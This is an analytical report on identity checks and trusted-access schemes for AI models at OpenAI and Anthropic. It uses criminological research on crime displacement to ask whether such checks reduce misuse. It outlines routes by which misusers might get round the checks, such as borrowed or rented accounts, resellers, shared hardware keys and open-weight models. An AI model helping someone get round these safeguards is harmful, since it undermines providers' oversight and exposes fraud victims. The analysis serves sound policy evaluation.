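# Identity checks on AI model access: do they reduce misuse or displace it?

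## What would it mean for identity checks to displace misuse of AI?

An identity check requires people to prove who they are, usually with a government document and a live photograph, before they can use a service or one of its capabilities. Banks have run these checks for decades, and some AI companies now do too, partly to stop people from using their models for fraud, hacking and other harm. Critics argue that people who want to misuse AI will go elsewhere. Criminologists know this objection from debates over locks, cameras and police patrols. They use the term "displacement" for offending that occurs elsewhere or in another form because something blocked it where it used to occur.

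Suppose a romance scammer uses a chatbot to keep up conversations with dozens of victims in languages he writes badly, and the company behind the chatbot asks for his passport. *Identity verification on Claude*, an Anthropic help page, describes what such a request involves. The user needs the physical document, not a photocopy or screenshot, and may also have to take a live selfie on a phone. The scammer does not want his name on the account, so he can give up, find someone whose identity will pass, or try another service. In all three cases, the company's records may show the same thing, an account that never finished verification.

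### Who controls access to a model

Which of these routes he can take depends on how developers release their models. A language model is a large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, that training has adjusted. A closed model runs only on servers that its developer controls or authorises. Users send text and get text back, and *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) describes what happens in between as a hidden procedure that may involve several models and other components. API gating means offering a model only through the company's own servers, so that the company can limit, monitor and withdraw access. (An API, or application programming interface, is the channel through which other software sends its requests.) Identity checks depend on this arrangement because a company can refuse people access only while it controls the model.

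Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weight model and run it. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists the consequences as broader access, more room to customise, local use, and no way for the developer to withdraw the model or monitor its use. A developer could require a passport before the first download but could not control later copies. According to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), running the largest open-weight models takes substantial computing power and technical skill, which concentrates the risk from them among well-resourced actors. Romance scammers, however, probably don't need the largest models.

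Misuse means getting a model's help for a harmful purpose, and a misuse channel is any route to that help. A company's usage policy is its written rules on who may use its models and for what. Know-your-customer, or KYC, is the banking practice of verifying customers, assessing their risk and monitoring their activity. An identity check is only the first step of KYC, because it links a name to an account but doesn't establish what that person intends. A trusted access scheme gives verified users capabilities or looser safeguards that other users do not get. A reseller passes customers' requests to a model through its own accounts, with or without the developer's permission.

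### The forms displacement takes

In 1976 the criminologist Thomas Reppetto distinguished five ways in which thwarted offenders might adapt, and in 1990 Robert Barr and Ken Pease added a sixth. Andresen's (2010) encyclopedia entry, *Displacement*, describes all six. Their names vary slightly between authors. The right-hand column below applies each form to the scammer.

| Form | In ordinary crime | After an identity check on an AI model |
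|---|---|---|
| Spatial | A burglar moves to another neighbourhood | He moves to another provider or to an open-weight model |
| Temporal | A burglar comes when no patrol is out | He waits until he can get the same capability without a check |
| Tactical | A car thief learns to defeat the new lock | He uses the same model through someone else's account, or works without AI |
| Target | A burglar picks the house without an alarm | He picks victims he can fool without the model's help |
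| Offence | A car thief turns to armed robbery | He drops romance scams and sells stolen card numbers |
| Replacement | A new burglar takes over from one in prison | Another scammer, who can pass the check, takes over the trade |

To distinguish spatial from tactical displacement, this report treats each model as a place. Switching to another model is therefore spatial displacement. Reaching the same model through a borrowed account or a reseller is tactical, because only the method changes.

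*Defining Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, does not count the sixth form as displacement. It reserves the word for changes that offenders make so that they can carry on offending, and treats a newcomer as a replacement. Whatever it is called, the mechanism is real enough to worry about. As Hamilton-Smith puts it in *Anticipated Consequences*, some opportunities are so lucrative that removing one offender just brings in the next. CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, reports that after the port of Rotterdam tightened its security, port employees became involved in cocaine trafficking, getting round security checks or handing over access cards. A close AI parallel would be a verified user with a clean record who rents out his account.

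Offenders can also combine forms of displacement. In his 1994 literature review, *Displacement*, Hesseling complains that most authors treat Reppetto's categories as if offenders chose one at a time, when a burglar may change neighbourhood, tools and working hours at once. The scammer might well move to a weaker model, write more of the messages himself and target people who speak his own language.

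### A provider is not a street

The fit is worse than the table makes it look, and it is worst for spatial displacement. A street offender who has to move faces real obstacles. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48* points out that easy targets and vulnerable victims cluster in some places and are scarce in others. Barnes's *Defining and Optimizing Displacement* draws on criminologist John Eck's idea of "familiarity decay", which is that the less familiar an alternative is, the less likely an offender is to take it up. A second chatbot is fairly familiar, since it has the same box to type in, and signing up may take minutes.

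Providers are still not interchangeable, because they differ in what their models can do, what those models refuse, what they charge and how much skill they require. *Understanding crime displacement* (Cornish and Clarke, 1987) offers a better guide to displacement than geography does. It uses "choice-structuring properties", the particular opportunities, drawbacks and benefits of a kind of crime, to judge how close a substitute the alternative is for a given offender and purpose. Nearly any current model is a close substitute if the purpose is to write fluent love letters, but perhaps very few are if it is to find a new flaw in a bank's software.

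A deeper mismatch is that the scam takes place in victims' inboxes and bank accounts, not in the model. The model is closer to what Hesseling calls a facilitator, an item that offenders need for a specific crime, such as the helmet a motorcycle thief must wear where riding bareheaded would get him stopped. Even that overstates the scammer's need for the model, since he can still write bad letters by himself. His use of AI and his offending can therefore change independently. He might stop using AI for good but continue the scam by hand, with fewer victims. Anyone who claims that a check "displaced misuse" ought to say whether they mean the use of AI or the offence.

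The analogy with burglary is even looser for target displacement. An alarm protects a particular house, which gives the burglar a reason to try next door, whereas a passport check at an AI company protects nobody in particular and affects the choice of victim only by changing what the offender is able to do. Andresen expects temporal displacement only from measures that apply at certain hours, such as patrols, and an identity check applies at all hours. But an offender who is blocked by the check has a reason to wait that a burglar facing a good lock doesn't, because AI capabilities spread, and he may be able to download next year what he can get today only by showing a passport.

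Researchers have never agreed on who counts as displaced, even for burglary. Barnes describes one study that counted a burglar as displaced only if he would normally commit another offence on the same day. At the other extreme, some researchers count anyone who does not give up crime altogether. Barnes observes that displacement can look impossible or inevitable depending on the definition. He also reports the view that an offender has not been displaced if he switches because the alternative is more lucrative, rather than because something blocked him. This distinction matters for AI because people constantly change providers for a lower price or a better model, so a scammer who moves to a competitor the month after a check begins may have been about to move anyway.

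### When the benefit spreads

Blocking crime in one place can also reduce it in others. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), gave this effect its standard name, diffusion of benefits. They described it as the reverse of displacement, because a measure's benefits extend beyond the places, people, crimes or times it covers. They identify two mechanisms, deterrence and discouragement. Deterrence occurs when offenders overestimate how far the risk reaches. A man who makes obscene phone calls cannot tell which households have caller ID, so he may stop calling anyone. Discouragement occurs when the reward no longer seems worth the effort. If enough coin-fed gas meters are removed from a housing estate, a burglar can no longer count on finding cash in the next house, so he may stop trying houses there.

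Both could happen with AI. Someone hoping to misuse it who hears that one large company requires passports may assume that they all do, or may find it too tedious to look for one that doesn't. But this kind of deterrence depends on uncertainty, and there is little at sign-up because anyone can open a registration page and see what is required. Checks after sign-up are harder to predict. Anthropic tells users only that they "might see" a prompt when they access certain capabilities or during routine integrity checks, so a misuser cannot easily rule out such a request in advance, at that company or at one with similar practices.

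### Less harm or more

Even if some misusers move elsewhere, the check hasn't necessarily failed. Barr and Pease distinguished benign displacement, which reduces harm or spreads it more fairly, from malign displacement, which makes matters worse. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing considers a move benign if the new crimes are less serious or fewer, fall less on children and the elderly, or no longer hit the same few victims repeatedly. It considers a move malign if any of these changes is reversed.

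In a hypothetical case, an identity check turns away 100 scammers who would each have taken $10,000 a year, or $1 million in total. Forty give up, and the other sixty move to a weaker model and take $5,000 each. The check has displaced most of the scammers but still cut total losses to $300,000. If the sixty instead find a model that refuses them nothing and take $20,000 each, losses rise to $1.2 million, even though forty scammers quit. The break-even point is about $16,700 per displaced scammer. Judging whether a check reduced harm therefore requires an estimate of what people did after they moved, as well as a count of how many moved.

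Displacement in AI can be malign even if the thefts get no larger. When someone leaves a monitored service for a model on his own computer, the service can no longer see his activity, so it can't notice a pattern and warn the victims. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* adds that users of local models can avoid or strip the watermarks and labels that a company might attach to its output, which makes phishing messages harder to spot.

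Barnes argues that prevention works best when it disrupts an offender's habits as much as possible, because a measure that forces only a small, easy adjustment may leave him knowing more methods than before. This would happen if the scammer responded to a passport request by learning to run his own model.

### Two simple views

One common opinion is that misusers always find another way. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 12* records what police officers hear about window locks and cameras: "all they do is move crime around, not prevent it". *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026), a position paper, similarly argues that AI access controls "fall apart once models become widely available", because people can leak, copy or rebuild even restricted models. In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) goes further and predicts that restricting access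 without offering a supervised alternative makes matters worse, by pushing activity out of partly auditable settings and into ones with minimal oversight. He writes mainly about limits on open-weight models, but his reasoning also applies to identity checks.

These arguments show that misusers have alternatives, but the claim that they always take them requires further assumptions. Andresen lists four, which he credits to the criminologist Steven Lab: offenders need to commit a certain amount of crime, much as a diabetic needs insulin at any price; they are willing to change how they offend; they act rationally; and alternatives are available. For AI, the last is easy to grant, but the first is doubtful for anyone who took up scamming because a chatbot made it easy. The third works against the claim, as Andresen notes, because an offender who weighs the drawbacks of crime against its rewards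 will stop once the drawbacks are great enough. Displacement is compatible with both compulsive and calculating offenders, as Gabor recognized in *The Crime Displacement Hypothesis* (1981), but only compulsive offenders have to switch to an alternative.

The claim that misuse is displaced is also very hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the missing misuse went somewhere nobody looked. That is a reason to distrust it as a default assumption. Clarke and Weisburd quote Pease's point that if thwarted burglars scattered into robbery, cheque fraud and drug dealing, even total displacement would be lost in the normal variation in crime rates.

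The number of blocked accounts doesn't show how much misuse was prevented overall, though some people treat each blocked account as misuse prevented. Companies have an obvious reason to favor that view, since they can count blocked accounts. Anthropic writes on its help page that identity verification "helps us prevent abuse", which may well be true of abuse on its own service. But a blocked user may have been honest, since the same page lists blurry photographs and expired documents among the reasons verification fails. He may have been a scammer whom the model was barely helping. Or he may have been dangerous and resumed his work on another service within an hour, and the company that blocked him would ordinarily have no way to know.

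## Which AI companies check identity now, and what does each check establish?

OpenAI and Anthropic both ask some users for government identity documents. Other developers and cloud platforms may have their own checks, but this comparison covers only these two companies. As of December 2026, their requirements range from a photograph of a passport to a reviewed application for one model.

A check can establish up to four things about a user: that they are a real person, who they are, who they work for, and what they intend to do. A live selfie is evidence that a person is holding the phone. A government document gives a name, and matching the selfie to the photo on the document links that name to the user's face. Evidence of where the user works has to come from company records or the employer. No document records what a user intends, so the AI company can only ask or watch what the user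 does.

Most current checks establish little more than that the user is a real person and what their name is, so a romance scammer with a valid passport can pass them without lying.

### Documents and selfies

OpenAI announced its check for API customers in April 2025. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025), an organisation that wanted OpenAI's most advanced models had to submit a government ID from a supported country. Each ID could verify one organisation every 90 days, so one person could vouch for about four organisations a year. The written rule has since become stricter. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a help page updated in October 2026, no longer mentions the 90 days. It says an individual can verify only one account or organisation and that further attempts may lead to blocked access.

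OpenAI now runs two checks and may require either or both. Identity verification requires an original, physical ID and, "if requested", a selfie. Business verification requires an organisation's legal name, address and official documents, and accurate information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may compare these details with registration or tax records and screen the business for risk. Advertisers need only the business check.

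OpenAI checks identity when users request certain products, features or models, and lets those who fail keep the access they already have. A scammer who is refused its newest model can therefore use an older one instead of going to a competitor, and the older model may write romance-scam messages just as well. OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* also describes a broader check, in which the company occasionally asks for a government ID to confirm that users are eligible for its services and makes no exceptions.

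Anthropic asks for nearly the same evidence. A contractor, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them through Persona's platform when needed, for instance to review an appeal. People verifying on behalf of an organisation provide its legal name, address and registration number as well as their own ID. Anthropic describes the rollout as limited to "a few use cases".

Both companies may ask for a selfie. When they don't, the check links the account to a document but not to the person who photographed it. Both require the physical document, which makes a stolen image of a passport less useful but doesn't stop someone who has borrowed the passport itself.

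The evidence about employers is weaker. When OpenAI announced its check, the research firm Forrester wrote in *OpenAI Requires Identity Verification For Access To Its Latest Models* that developers would probably have to "prove their affiliation with their organization". Under its current rules, OpenAI may ask the person submitting a business's documents to show that they are authorised to do so. Neither company's instructions mention documents from the colleagues who will later use the account, so a whole office can use it after one employee has shown a passport.

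A business's description of its plans shows what it intends only if the business is honest. Anthropic evidently doesn't treat verification as proof of good intentions, because its help page has an entry for people whose accounts it banned after they verified. The reasons it gives for these bans include repeated violations of the usage policy.

An identity check can help a company enforce a ban, even if it doesn't reveal what the user plans to do. Without a check, a banned user can come back with a new email address. If each identity document works for only one account, the user needs somebody else's document or a provider that doesn't ask for one.

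### Who owns the customer

Anthropic also restricts customers by location and ownership. *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* explains an earlier policy that barred organisations controlled from places where Anthropic doesn't sell, such as China, wherever those organisations operated. The policy covered any entity more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those places. One of Anthropic's stated concerns was distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs).

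An updated version took effect on 12 November 2026. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (2026) reports that the restriction applies to any entity that is incorporated or headquartered in an unsupported region, or that is majority-owned or controlled by people or organisations there. Anthropic called this a clarification of its existing policy. *Anthropic API usage policy*, from the policy tracker ConductAtlas, reports that the rules extend to people who reach Claude through a cloud provider or another company's software. These people might never open an account with Anthropic.

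The ownership rule depends on whom a customer works for, and a passport provides very little information about that. An engineer in Singapore with a Singaporean passport may work for a local subsidiary of a Chinese company. His employer is ineligible even though he is using his own name. The registration number that Anthropic collects from organisations could lead to ownership records, but only where a public register keeps them and an owner hasn't hidden behind intermediate companies.

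### Trusted access for security work

OpenAI's cybersecurity scheme collects much more evidence about employers and purposes. It began as a pilot on 5 February 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the same request, such as "find vulnerabilities in my code", may come from a programmer who wants to fix them or an intruder who wants to exploit them, so OpenAI decided to consider the person as well as the request. In April it widened the scheme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams, according to *OpenAI Scales Verified Access to GPT-5.4-Cyber for Defenders*, a third-party summary.

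Members get answers that other users don't. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares responses to a request for a working exploit of a published flaw in React, a widely used tool for building websites. The standard version of GPT-5.5 refused, and the trusted-access version wrote the exploit. When OpenAI asked for an attack on a live target, the trusted-access version also refused, but a more permissive model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, built the attack and tried it on a test server.

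Since August the scheme has had two tiers, which OpenAI calls Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Blue removes some of the automatic filters around general-purpose models, while Red provides models trained for security work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of the most dangerous requests, such as bypassing a login or chaining several exploits together. GPT-5.6 Sol, a general-purpose model, completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, so getting into Blue would give an attacker almost no extra help with such requests. GPT-5.6-Cyber, the Red model, completed 95.0%.

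The application covers more than identity. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* lists a government ID check, KYC identity checks and signals such as the health of the applicant's device, with Persona again running the process. OpenAI may also ask about the applicant's organisation, its security capabilities and its planned defensive work. OpenAI bars members from reselling their access or sharing it with outside users.

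An organisation applies through the owner of its workspace or API account, and OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* directs other members to that owner. In practice, the employer vouches for its staff. This is better evidence of who someone works for than a passport is, though its reliability depends on how carefully the employer manages its accounts.

Since 1 September 2026, individual members have also needed a hardware security key, a physical device used to log in. Those without one drop back to standard access. *OpenAI will gate its most capable cyber models*, an article published by the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards, argues that a key nobody can phish or copy makes compromised accounts harder to resell. The key shows that whoever logs in holds the device registered to the account, so a member can still give someone else access by handing over both his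 password and his key.

The specialist models require approval beyond the identity check. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* states that Blue approval applies only to a particular combination of person or service, workspace or project, model, and product, and that Red requires separate approval. GPT-6 Cyber requires its own further approval, and customers must list the internet addresses they will use it from. OpenAI rates that model "Critical" for cybersecurity, a level above GPT-5.6-Cyber's "High" rating.

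Even here, OpenAI collects only a description of the member's plans and a legal attestation. A determined liar can supply both, so the check does not establish what the member intends. In May OpenAI wrote that to broaden access responsibly it would have to be more certain who its users are, which systems they are targeting and whether they are authorised to do the work. Nobody can confirm what a stranger intends, but the owner of a system can confirm that they agreed to a test, so authorisation is more practical to check.

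After approval, OpenAI relies on automated safeguards that look for suspicious activity and can suspend access while the company reviews the activity. OpenAI acknowledges that these safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate research or defensive work.

### Routers and gateways

Some customers reach a model through a reseller, such as a router or gateway that offers many companies' models through one connection. Since 20 November 2026, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have required any service to get approval before giving third parties direct access to OpenAI's models. An app that only uses a model to power its own features doesn't need approval under this rule.

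Services approved by OpenAI must apply protections that meet its standards, investigate suspected misuse and align their enforcement, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). On enforcement, the Chinese business site Huxiu reports in *OpenAI“招安”孙宇晨* (2026) that if one service bans a user, the others must refuse that user too.

A ban shared between resellers would be a significant change, because a user banned by one could no longer move to the next. For that to work, the second reseller would have to recognise the user. OpenAI already accepts "safety identifiers", labels that a business customer attaches to each of its users. If a business supplies them, OpenAI can suspend one person for suspicious cyber activity, after human review and warnings, instead of cutting off everyone who shares the account. But as Huxiu explains, the labels let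 OpenAI tell users apart without learning who they are. One reseller's label doesn't identify the user to another, so a shared ban would need something that stays the same across resellers, such as a document or a payment card. Huxiu reports that OpenAI has given no details of how enforcement will work.

The policy does not require approved services to collect passports, but they may struggle to comply without knowing something about their customers. Huxiu gives the example of b.ai, a gateway founded by the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Justin Sun, which has more than two million users and promotes blockchain logins and anonymous payment. Huxiu thinks b.ai must either change substantially or give up OpenAI's models. What unapproved resellers can still do is a separate question, and the rule has been in force for only about two weeks.

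### The rules side by side

| Rule | Date | Who it applies to | Evidence or test | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI identity verification | April 2025; current terms October 2026 | Users who want certain models or features | Physical ID, selfie if requested | A real person and a name |
| OpenAI business verification | Current terms October 2026 | Organisations that want certain products | Official company documents, possible check against public records | That the business exists, and sometimes that the applicant may act for it |
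| Anthropic identity and business verification | In use by August 2026 | Users of certain capabilities, or users caught by integrity and safety checks | Physical ID, possible selfie; organisations add registration details | A real person and a name, plus some details of the business |
| OpenAI Trusted Access for Cyber (Daybreak) | February 2026; hardware keys since 1 September | People and organisations doing security work | ID, account security, planned work, legal attestation | A real person and a name, some evidence of employer, a stated purpose |
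| Anthropic ownership rule | 12 November 2026 | All customers | Location, headquarters, majority ownership and control | Nothing by itself; it sets who is eligible |
| OpenAI approval for intermediaries | 20 November 2026 | Services that give others direct access to its models | OpenAI's review of the service | Facts about the service, not about its users |

### Selected customers and government orders

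A company can also choose its customers one by one instead of screening the public. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking ability. It gave the model only to selected organisations so that they could secure their own software, according to Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). This kind of selection starts with the user's employer, which an ordinary document check hardly examines. OpenAI has combined the two approaches. It released GPT-6 Astra widely but restricted some of the model's cybersecurity capabilities, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026).

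Governments can override all of these arrangements. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which it restored on 1 July, as Lawfare reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). One of them was Claude Mythos 5. The blogger Tyson Cung writes in *Claude Mythos Banned* that about 150 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and the security firm CrowdStrike, lost access to it overnight despite having been vetted.

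## How often does crime move elsewhere when it is blocked?

Researchers who look for displacement find signs of it in roughly a quarter of cases. When they can estimate its size, less crime usually moves than the intervention prevents. This standard summary of several decades of research is probably right for street crime. But researchers have mostly studied locks, lighting, cameras and police patrols, and they have mostly checked only the surrounding streets.

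### What the reviews found

The best-known figures come from *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits* (Guerette and Bowers, 2009), a review of 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. This approach makes particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding instead of trying to change the people who commit them. The review contains 574 observations because some evaluations covered several forms of displacement or measured it more than once. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The breakdown below comes from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, whose rows add up to 572.

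| Form | Observations | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 272 | 62 (23%) | 100 (37%) |
| Offence | 140 | 36 (26%) | 22 (16%) |
| Target | 80 | 26 (33%) | 19 (24%) |
| Tactical | 49 | 11 (22%) | 6 (12%) |
| Temporal | 31 | 11 (36%) | 5 (16%) |
| All | 572 | 146 (26%) | 152 (27%) |

The totals in the last row are nearly equal, but the results differ by form. Benefits spread to nearby places more often than crime moved there. Across the other four forms combined, displacement was more common than diffusion, appearing in 84 of 300 observations (28%) compared with 52 (17%). The reassuring claim that benefits spread as often as crime moves therefore depends mainly on the geographic results. Only 49 observations concern tactical displacement, which in AI would include borrowing someone else's account.

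The 26% figure is the share of observations in which something looked like displacement, not the share of blocked crime that moved. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers independently recorded whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. More burglaries on the next street would be consistent with displacement, but a newly arrived gang could cause them too. The tally also counts an increase of two burglaries the same as an increase of two hundred.

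Guerette and Bowers compared displacement with a measure's direct effect in the 13 studies that had enough data. Where crime moved to nearby places, it rose there by less, on average, than it fell in the protected area, so the measures still reduced crime overall. Earlier reviews also suggested that displacement was limited. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that only three of the 33 studies Eck examined in 1993 found substantial displacement. Of the 55 studies in Hesseling's 1994 review, 40% found none.

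In *Spatial Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011) reviewed 44 studies and pooled the results of the 16 that had the before-and-after figures needed for a meta-analysis. On average, crime and disorder fell significantly where police concentrated their efforts. Any increases nearby were not statistically significant, and the benefits were more likely to spread to nearby areas than crime was to move there. Telep and colleagues (2014) reached similar conclusions about policing across larger areas. These reviews share some studies, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

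CREST's more recent review, which covers research published up to March 2021, found signs of displacement in 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure it (55%) and signs of diffusion in 30 of 33 (91%). The unit of counting probably explains much of the large gap between these figures and Guerette and Bowers's. CREST counted whole studies, so a study that checked for four forms of displacement and found one counted as showing displacement, whereas Guerette and Bowers would have recorded one yes and three noes.

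CREST concludes that diffusion is more likely than displacement, but its percentages for the two have different denominators. Evaluators have good reason to start measuring diffusion when they see crime fall in the next street, but may not report having looked for it if they see no change. The review also has little evidence on any kind of displacement except spatial. It found spatial displacement in 28 studies but tactical displacement in only three, two about burglary and one about pirates who changed their methods after security at sea improved.

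Blocking crime in one place often neither pushes it into nearby areas nor benefits them. Evaluators of the New Deal for Communities, a British programme for poor neighbourhoods, examined 383 zones bordering the areas it served. Benefits had spread to 23% of the zones and crime had moved into 2%, while about three-quarters showed no sign of either. *Is Crime Displacement Inevitable?* (2025) describes a 2024 study of Dallas, where violent crime fell by an average of 11% in the targeted places during the first year. The study found no evidence that the violence had moved nearby.

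### Measuring how much moves

Kate Bowers and Shane Johnson devised the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ) to compare what happened next door with what happened in the protected area. It needs crime counts from three places: the protected area A, its neighbour B, and a control area C that the measure should not affect. With 0 for the period before the measure and 1 for the period after it, the formula is:

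WDQ = (B1/C1 − B0/C0) ÷ (A1/C1 − A0/C0)

Dividing by C adjusts for wider trends, so that a citywide fall in crime is not counted as a local effect in A and B.

Suppose burglaries in A drop from 100 to 60 after residents fit new locks. In B they rise from 50 to 55, and in C they stay at 200. The top of the formula is 55/200 − 50/200, or 0.025, and the bottom is 60/200 − 100/200, or −0.2. The quotient is −0.125, which means displacement has undone one-eighth of the gain, as five extra burglaries in B offset five of the 40 prevented in A.

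| Quotient | What happened in the neighbouring area |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | Crime fell by more than in the protected area |
| Between 0 and 1 | Crime fell too, by less than in the protected area |
| 0 | No change relative to the control area |
| Between −1 and 0 | Crime rose, undoing part of the gain |
| −1 | Crime rose by as much as it fell in the protected area |
| Below −1 | Crime rose by more than it fell in the protected area |

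If burglaries in B had fallen to 40, the quotient would be 0.25, meaning that B benefited a quarter as much as the protected area. If they had risen to 95, the quotient would be −1.125, and the locks would have left the two areas worse off overall.

This reading works only if crime in A fell relative to C. If the locks failed and crime in A went up, the bottom of the formula becomes positive, and a positive quotient then means that both areas got worse. The quotient is also very sensitive to changes in the control area. If A and B stay as they were in the first example but burglaries in C fall from 200 to 180, the quotient goes from −0.125 to −0.333, so a 10% drop in an area unconnected to the locks nearly triples the apparent displacement.

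The researcher also has to decide where B ends. A narrow ring misses offenders who went further, while a wide one makes a small rise hard to tell from normal variation in local crime. The quotient weights all crimes equally, so it can't distinguish benign displacement from malign.

### Jersey City

Most of the studies in these reviews tested whether a measure worked and checked for displacement afterwards. Displacement was the main subject of *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2010), carried out in Jersey City, New Jersey. The researchers chose sites where displacement ought to be easy to see. They wanted crimes that people commit for money, because they assumed those offenders would feel pressure to carry on. They avoided sites with physical barriers around them. They also wanted enough crime in the surrounding streets to reveal a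 fall, but not so much that it would hide a rise.

The researchers studied two sites, one known for street prostitution and the other for drugs and violence. They dropped a third, for burglary, because the police did not carry out the plan consistently. Around each of the two sites, the researchers drew two rings, one right next to the site and one further out. Officers carried maps and had to justify any arrest they made in the rings, so that extra policing would not affect what happened there.

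The police cracked down hard inside the sites. At the drug site, nine narcotics officers replaced the previous two. At the prostitution site, female officers posed as prostitutes in seven operations against clients, and the city fenced off a patch of woodland. Trained observers made more than 6,000 observations before, during and after the crackdowns, each time recording what they saw on a single block for 20 minutes.

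Street prostitution fell by almost 70% in the first month, from about three incidents per observation to one. It also fell in both rings, by 38% to 64% after adjustment for citywide trends, and most of these declines were statistically significant. Observed drug activity fell by 55% in the first month. It also fell sharply in the rings around the drug site, but there had been less activity there to begin with, and the adjusted declines were not statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The study had no comparison sites, so its findings depend heavily on the citywide adjustment.

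The researchers also asked offenders why they had stayed. Most lived close by. They had regular customers and people who would help if something went wrong. The drug sellers were afraid of whoever already controlled the next corner. "You can't deal in areas you aren't living in; it ain't your turf," one told them. Only three of the prostitutes interviewed (9.7%) and six of the people arrested at the drug site (11.8%) had moved.

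About twice as many had changed their methods. The study's longer final report, *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (Weisburd, Wyckoff and colleagues, 2004), puts the figures at 19.4% and 25.5%. Some prostitutes, for instance, had clients phone ahead and collect them from home. The researchers argue that this still reduces crime, because appointments take more effort than standing on a corner, and they may be right. But observers on the street could not count prostitution indoors, so the 70% fall in street prostitution probably overstates the overall fall.

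The final report also contains some evidence of displacement. In the outer ring around the prostitution site, researchers counted more condoms, needles and broken glass during the crackdown than before it. An ethnographer who spent time with the women found more movement than the researchers had found through interviews. Weisburd and colleagues give a good reason for the difference. They had interviewed people arrested inside the target areas, and anyone who had successfully moved was less likely to be among them. They think the movement was scattered and brief, and that no new red-light district formed.

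Arrests may also explain some of the fall in the rings. Many of the offenders spent long periods off the streets, and some had presumably been working the surrounding blocks too. Identity checks on AI access don't result in anyone being locked up, so they wouldn't produce that part of the Jersey City benefit.

### Bogotá

Two sites in one American city are limited evidence. *Place-Based Interventions at Scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2021) reports a far larger experiment, run in Bogotá in 2016. The researchers and the city randomly assigned 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. The researchers found no significant reduction in crime, and their estimates rule out a total fall of more than 2%.

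The study was large so that it could detect small changes in crime. In the median study of hot-spot policing, which concentrates patrols on the few streets with the most crime, each group has fewer than 30 hot spots. That is enough to reveal a large fall on the patrolled streets, but it may miss a small rise spread over many others. *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019), the working paper that preceded the article, gives a best estimate that the two programmes directly prevented about 100 crimes on the streets (stretches between two intersections) that received them. On streets within 250 metres of extra patrols, crime rose by only 0.017 incidents per street, but there were about 52,000 such streets. Overall, the paper estimates that the city had about 800 more crimes than it would have had without the programmes, an increase of 2%.

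That figure is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 900 fewer crimes to about 1,900 more. Taken literally, the estimates also imply that about nine crimes appeared nearby for each one prevented, which relocation alone is very unlikely to explain. It is safer to conclude that the programmes did not reduce crime much, if at all, and that some of any crime they did prevent may have moved elsewhere.

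The police made no more arrests on the patrolled streets than elsewhere, so any effect must have come from offenders deciding to stop or go somewhere else, rather than from their being in custody. In this respect, the policing in Bogotá resembles an identity check more than the policing in Jersey City does.

Property crime and violent crime also seemed to respond differently. In their working paper, Blattman and colleagues estimate that there were 990 more property crimes and 177 fewer violent ones across the city. Neither change is statistically significant alone, but the difference between them is close to the usual threshold (p = 0.071). They suggest that thieves plan their crimes and will move to another street if they have to, while someone who might have started a fight calms down. If they are right, identity checks may displace fraud more than they prevent it, because fraud is much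 more like theft than like a fight.

But a reanalysis reverses the result. Zhong (2024), in *Unconditional Randomization Tests for Interference*, objects to the original test for displacement, which compared the real outcome with outcomes from many simulated assignments of patrols, assuming that patrols had no effect on any street. When the data contradict that assumption, crime may have moved, or patrols may merely have reduced crime where the police went. In simulations modelled on Bogotá, this kind of test gave false positives about 10% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Zhong used only streets that went without extra patrols in both the real and the simulated assignment, which isolates the effect on neighbouring streets.

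With this method, violent crime moved but property crime did not. The evidence for violent crime is modest, because the result is significant only at the 10% level after a correction for testing several distances. Zhong's own explanation is that some violence in Bogotá's hot spots, such as contract killing, may be a business that can operate anywhere, while thieves depend on places with something to steal. Both explanations are plausible, so plausibility alone seems to settle little. Calculated crimes may still move while impulsive ones do not, but the Bogotá results are weak support for that idea.

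### Why displacement is usually partial

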